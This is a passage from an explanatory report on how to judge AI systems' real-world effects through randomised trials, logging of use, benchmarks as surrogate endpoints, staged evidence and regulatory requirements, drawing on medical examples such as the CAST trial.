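The meaning of a result depends on what help the comparison group had. In some studies that group could only search the internet, while in others it could use human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so even those working without AI had some help. Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Researchers can at least avoid telling the people who score the work which group produced it.

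One expert thought phased releases were a missed opportunity to measure a product's effect. Companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, so randomising the order in which people get it would take little extra effort. These interviews identify problems but don't show how common they are, and only one of the 16 experts worked at an AI company.

### What to record in case nothing changes

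If a trial finds the same outcomes with and without a system, Wallace and colleagues recommend asking whether the rule itself failed or the way staff introduced it did. That is hard to answer afterwards if nobody measured the steps between the system's introduction and the outcomes.

| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether staff opened the output before deciding | Nobody read it |
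| What they had planned, and what they decided | They already agreed with it |
| Their reason for rejecting a recommendation | They distrusted it or knew something it didn't include |
| Whether and when the patient received the care | The care came late or not at all |
| The same care in the comparison group | Usual practice was already similar |
| The version of the system and its alert threshold | The system changed during the trial |
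| Staff time | It took time away from other work |

Yang and colleagues explain why records of a model's use also matter when researchers have only routine data. If a hospital has never used the model, its data contain no examples of how clinicians respond to it, so researchers have to take that information from elsewhere or make assumptions. If the hospital uses the model and logs each use, they can at least separate decisions made with it from those made without it. If it keeps no log, "usual care" is an unknown mixture of the two. Even a log may record only that a recommendation appeared on the screen, not whether anyone read it.

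The framework requires researchers to say first whether they want to estimate the effect of carrying out every recommendation or the effect of the model in ordinary care, where clinicians use their judgement and beds run out. A hospital deciding whether to keep a model usually needs to know its effect in ordinary care. The framework doesn't include a method for estimating either effect.

For assistants that draft text, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest recording what people edit and how long they take. An unchanged draft may be accurate, or the reviewer may not have read it carefully. Reviewers' edits can also be wrong. In one study in which AI extracted data on hospital quality, the human reviewers were at fault in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI.

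Some of these measurements can change the behaviour they record. Having to write down a plan before seeing the score may make nurses think harder about falls. Requiring plans for only a small random sample of patients in both groups limits this effect. Staff may also complete a checklist carefully at first and skip it once they think they know it, so records of use need to continue throughout the trial.

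## Can benchmarks stand in for trials when models change quickly?

A benchmark can stand in for a trial if systems with better scores reliably produce better outcomes for the people who use them. Medicine accepts some such stand-ins, called surrogates, but many have failed when researchers checked them. Nobody seems to have shown that any AI benchmark predicts outcomes this reliably, although there is some evidence that people work faster with more capable models. A stand-in would be useful because a trial may take a year, and users may have moved on to a newer model by then.

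### The objection from speed

Bean and colleagues collected the data for their trial of medical advice in autumn 2024 and published the results in 2026, when all three models they tested were out of date. Releases can be only weeks apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found that the trend held up well. Every variation changed the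 doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were less certain.

Waiting for a trial also lets preventable harm continue if the system works. Suppose 100,000 people could use a new assistant, and 10,000 of them would have a bad outcome each year without it. Suppose also that the assistant has a 70% chance of preventing 1,000 of those outcomes a year and a 30% chance of causing 500 more. Giving it to everyone would prevent 550 bad outcomes a year on average (0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 500).

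A company that first gives the assistant to a random half for a year prevents 275 bad outcomes in that year. If it then keeps the assistant only when the trial shows a benefit, it prevents about 700 a year on average (0.7 × 1,000). Compared with giving everyone the assistant from the start, the company prevents 275 fewer bad outcomes during the trial and 150 more in each later year. The result therefore has to stay valid for almost two years after the trial to make up for the delay. If a new model made the result worthless after three months, the company would have done better to skip the trial.

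This is a strong argument against withholding a promising system from half of its users, but a much weaker one against any comparison group. If the company held back a random tenth, the trial would lead to 55 extra bad outcomes instead of 275 and make up for them in about five months. With these numbers, it would still correctly show whether the system helps or harms at least 94% of the time. The other nine-tenths would be exposed to any harm from the system, so this design suits an assistant that drafts letters better than one that chooses drugs.

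### How quickly a result goes out of date

A trial's result can remain useful after the model it tested has been replaced. A better fall-risk model would flag more of the patients who go on to fall, but it would not by itself make staff act on the flags or make their precautions work. On the Australian wards, nurses took many more precautions and patients still fell about as often. That result would be just as discouraging for a hospital that gets its risk scores from a newer model.

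Trial results go out of date faster when people change how they use a system. The developers METR studied were 19% slower with AI in early 2025 and probably faster by the end of that year, when they could hand whole tasks to agents. The first result would therefore have been a poor guide for a manager in 2026.

Usefulness may also grow more slowly than benchmark performance. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although METR now calls the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

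*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's estimate, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways. Progress could also be fast despite the gap, since a much shorter horizon can still double every few months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, trial results may stay useful for longer than the benchmarks suggest.

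### A surrogate that failed

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper.

Lowering blood pressure, for example, does nothing that a patient would notice at the time, but trials have repeatedly shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that a new blood pressure drug therefore only needed to lower blood pressure and did not need a trial that counted strokes.

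Irregular heartbeats looked like an equally promising surrogate. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also save lives. Its researchers tried them on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them (75%), found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned each of these patients to that drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure in everyone they randomised.

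*Preliminary report* (1989) found that, over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. If they had measured only heartbeats, they would have recommended both drugs.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors also read too much into the failure, applying the result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not included. Similarly, a disappointing trial of GPT-4o for medical advice is only weak evidence about a much later model, and even weaker evidence about a different use.

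### What a surrogate has to show

Extra heartbeats did predict which patients would die. To judge a treatment by a surrogate, though, we need to know whether changing the surrogate changes the outcome. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call the first property individual-level surrogacy and the second trial-level surrogacy.

Researchers can check the first in any group of patients. For the second, they need several randomised trials that each measured a treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the outcome. They then calculate R², the share of the variation between trials in the effect on the outcome that the effect on the surrogate accounts for. An R² of 1 means the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, and an R² of 0 means it doesn't predict it at all.

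| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breast tumour left after drug treatment | Survival without a relapse or similar event | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Survival without relapse, HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Survival without progression, advanced bowel cancer, older trials | Survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
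| The same, in a later analysis | Survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the first row, patients with no tumour left had a relapse or similar event at less than half the rate of the others, so the surrogate was an excellent predictor for individual patients. But a drug's success in clearing more tumours was almost no help in predicting whether it would prevent relapses.

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why this can happen, and each could apply to AI:

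- The treatment may have other effects. A cancer drug can shrink tumours and also be toxic, and a chatbot can be right more often and also more convincing when it is wrong.
- Something else may improve both the surrogate and the outcome. Patients with milder disease do better on both. If skilled workers choose the highest-scoring models, their work will look better whether or not the models help.
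- People may respond to the surrogate. Doctors treat patients more aggressively if some tumour remains, which can cancel out the difference between two drugs. Similarly, people may check a weak model's answers more carefully than a strong model's.

The bowel cancer figures suggest that a surrogate can also stop working. Buyse and colleagues think the surrogate may have become less reliable because patients whose cancer progressed had more treatments available by the later trials. A benchmark validated with 2025 models could likewise fail with 2027 models, so rapid change is a problem for surrogates as well as trials.

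*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely used framework with three levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest: a plausible reason to expect the surrogate to work, an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individuals, and an association between treatment effects on the two across trials. Most AI benchmarks have only the first. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, exam scores poorly predicted how well users did, even though it is plausible that a model with better exam scores gives better medical advice. In ChatBench, the model with the higher score helped people more, but the study compared only two models, which is far too few to estimate an R².

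### Do people do better with better models?

Experiments that randomly assign people to many different models come closest to trial-level evidence. In Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing a test comparing two web pages. Each worked with one of 13 language models or with none. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the participant's $15 payment.

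Having any model helped a lot. The average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9, and participants earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished faster. Newer models seemed to help more, cutting task time by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task, for each year of model progress. That gain is useful but tiny next to a tenfold increase in time horizon.

The 8% estimate is also uncertain. The analysis treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the trend may come from the difference between having a model and having none. When Merali replaced release date with the computing power behind each model, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 6% reduction in time, but this result could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31). The trend over time was also not statistically significant for tasks that required several steps in other software.

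The findings on quality are a more direct test of benchmarks, because graders also marked what the models produced on their own. This comparison covers only the tasks that participants could do without other software.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with any of the models | About 4.3, however strong the model |

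People improved the work of the weaker models and made the work of the strongest ones worse. A benchmark with the same tasks and grading would have shown large gains from one model to the next, while the quality of people's finished work stayed flat. The payment scheme may explain some of this, because participants had no financial reason to aim for a six. It can't explain all of it, since their average was below five and many missed the bonus.

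*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reported better results from an earlier experiment, in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. With ten times as much computing power behind the model, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. Perhaps people can hand over a good translation almost unchanged but are more inclined to rewrite a consultant's report.

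More capable models therefore seem to make people faster, and in translation they also improve the work. But neither experiment validates a benchmark, because both relate people's performance to a model's computing power or release date instead of its test scores. Both also graded short tasks without checking whether a client made a better decision. Participants in the 2025 experiment used a plain chat window, so the results may underestimate what current agents can do for them.

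### Proposals for something faster than a trial

The cheapest proposal is to replace people with simulated users. At least two studies have compared them with real users. In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated patients did far better than real people. ChatBench trained simulated users on real conversations, and they tracked real users moderately well. Both comparisons used answers to set questions, so they are not evidence that a simulation can predict recoveries, injuries or what someone has learned a month later.

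Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, would make simulated users part of a larger framework called SCU-GenEval. It has four stages: list the people a system affects and their goals, choose measures of those goals, predict how the system could change people's abilities, and then measure the changes over time for each group. They define a system's utility as

utility = ability after using the system − ability before

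or, alternatively, as the difference between what people can do with the system and without it at the same moment. The first version can show whether people lose skills, but it needs a comparison group, because people's abilities change for other reasons too.

To make this practical, Mondal and Bhardwaj want organisations to collect outcome data in a standard form, and researchers to use the data to calibrate simulated users and quick measures for particular groups. Their example is an invented coding assistant that has excellent benchmark scores and helps senior engineers but harms juniors and security reviewers. A simulation of a junior engineer takes nine days to run, instead of the year a study would take, and shows a 23% loss of unassisted skill. These numbers are hypothetical, and the paper reports no test of the simulators or quick measures against real outcomes.

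Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that simulated users may share the blind spots of the systems they test, so they would not approve a release on simulation alone. Calibrating a simulation still requires the slow studies it is meant to replace, though one good study might serve for several later models. They also argue that the cost of evaluation is small next to the harm it prevents. This does not fully answer the objection that trials are too slow, because people also miss out on a system's benefits while they wait.

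In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned expert advice and existing benchmarks into 809 measures of chatbot behaviour, such as whether a chatbot guides a student's reasoning or just does the homework. An AI system played teenage and adult users in six-turn conversations with ten models, and another AI system judged the replies. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour.

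In 83.3% of sampled cases, most of the human experts who reviewed them agreed with the AI judge. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67, a fairly good result. This supports the claim that the judge can recognise the behaviours. ImpactBench measures behaviour that experts expect to have an impact. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe no test of whether people who use the higher-scoring models end up healthier or learn more, and they write that evaluation must ultimately connect behaviour to such outcomes.

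A fourth option is to run a trial of a type of use and let the model change. A clinic network could randomly assign clinicians to work with or without an assistant, install each new version as it is released, and record which version each clinician had. The trial would measure the benefit of having a regularly updated assistant, which is closer to what the network is buying than the benefit of one version. It would measure outcomes directly, so it wouldn't need a surrogate. However, an average over versions can hide a version that did harm.

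Such a trial could also test a benchmark. At each update, the network could give the new version to a random half of the clinicians who have the assistant and keep the rest on the old one for a few weeks. Each update would then pair a change in the benchmark score with a change in the outcome. After ten or twelve updates, researchers could estimate an R² like those in the table of cancer trials, although probably with a wide interval. They would have enough updates sooner if the model changed often.

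### Evidence in stages

An organisation doesn't have to choose between a benchmark and a large trial. It can collect evidence in stages, and stop or go back when a stage turns out badly. For an assistant that comments on clinicians' care plans, the stages could be:

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Is the advice right? | Realistic cases, some with missing facts | Dangerous advice is more common than in clinicians' own plans |
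| Silent running | Is it right for this clinic's patients? | Expert review of comments that no clinician sees | It does much worse than on the benchmark |
| Small supervised use | Do clinicians make better plans with it? | Plans before and after the advice, with a senior doctor checking each one | Clinicians accept bad advice as readily as good |
| Comparative trial | Do patients do better, or as well at lower cost? | Recoveries, referrals and staff time against usual practice | Patients do worse, or the results rule out a worthwhile benefit |
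| Continued measurement | Does the benefit survive updates? | A small random group without the assistant, and a log of versions | The benefit disappears or serious errors increase |

For a safety tool that alerts trained staff when a chatbot user seems suicidal, they could be:

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Does it recognise people at risk? | Labelled conversations, nearly all of them harmless, as in real use | It misses too many people at every workable setting |
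| Silent running | How many alerts would staff get? | Live conversations, including a random sample of unflagged ones | Staff could not answer the alerts in time |
| Small supervised use | Do staff respond in time, and do users accept help? | Response times, and what users do next | Users hide their distress or leave |
| Comparative trial | Do fewer people come to harm? | Follow-up of everyone in the groups with and without the alerts | Harm increases, including among unflagged users |
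| Continued measurement | Does it still work as users and models change? | Repeated checks of missed cases and of users' outcomes | Missed cases rise or the benefit fades |

Silent running needs an exception here, because a reviewer who reads that someone is in immediate danger has to act. The trial's comparison group should also keep the usual safeguards, such as helpline numbers.

Only the first two stages, which can take days or weeks, need repeating for every new model. The supervised stage is worth repeating if the new model behaves differently, for example by acting on its own instead of giving advice. A new trial makes sense if people use the system in a new way or usual practice has changed. This approach relies on continued measurement to catch harmful updates that the early stages miss.

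How much testing a system needs should also depend on what can go wrong. An assistant that drafts routine emails needs little more than a benchmark and a few weeks in which a random group goes without it, because users can see most of its mistakes and fix them. A tool that helps decide whether to investigate a family, or which drug to prescribe, should go through every stage before wide use. For the many systems in between, the most useful considerations are probably how bad a mistake could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how many people it would affect before someone noticed. If the worst outcomes are too rare for a feasible trial, researchers can measure a closely related outcome, as the Colorado study did with hospital visits.

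### What the rules require after release

Drug regulators compromise between speed and proof. Buyse and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the disappearance of a breast tumour as grounds for accelerated approval, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this position ambiguous, given the R² of 0.03, but it does require a company that gets early access to patients because of a surrogate to show later that the drug helps.

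The European Union's AI Act has no such second step. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, once the rules apply to them, to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This is to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths. None of this requires a comparison with people who don't have the system, so a provider could comply without knowing whether its system helps anyone. General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, although developers of the most capable models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

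European law requires manufacturers of medical devices to weigh a device's benefits against its risks and to keep that assessment up to date after release. But the law's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a manufacturer may be able to rely largely on evidence that a diagnostic tool is accurate.

In the United States, many AI devices reach the market once the manufacturer shows they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, often without a trial of patient outcomes. For updates, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" listing the changes it expects to make to a model and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This removes much of the regulatory delay, but the tests in such plans mainly measure the device's performance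 rather than patient outcomes.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect when it declines. The request imposes no obligations, but the FDA can already order studies of some devices after release, so it could ask for evidence of benefit in particular cases. Some critics of benchmarks ask for less. Mondal and Bhardwaj call on the FDA and its European counterpart to require tests on outside patient populations before approval. This is external validation, which would leave a tool at Level 3 of the five levels.
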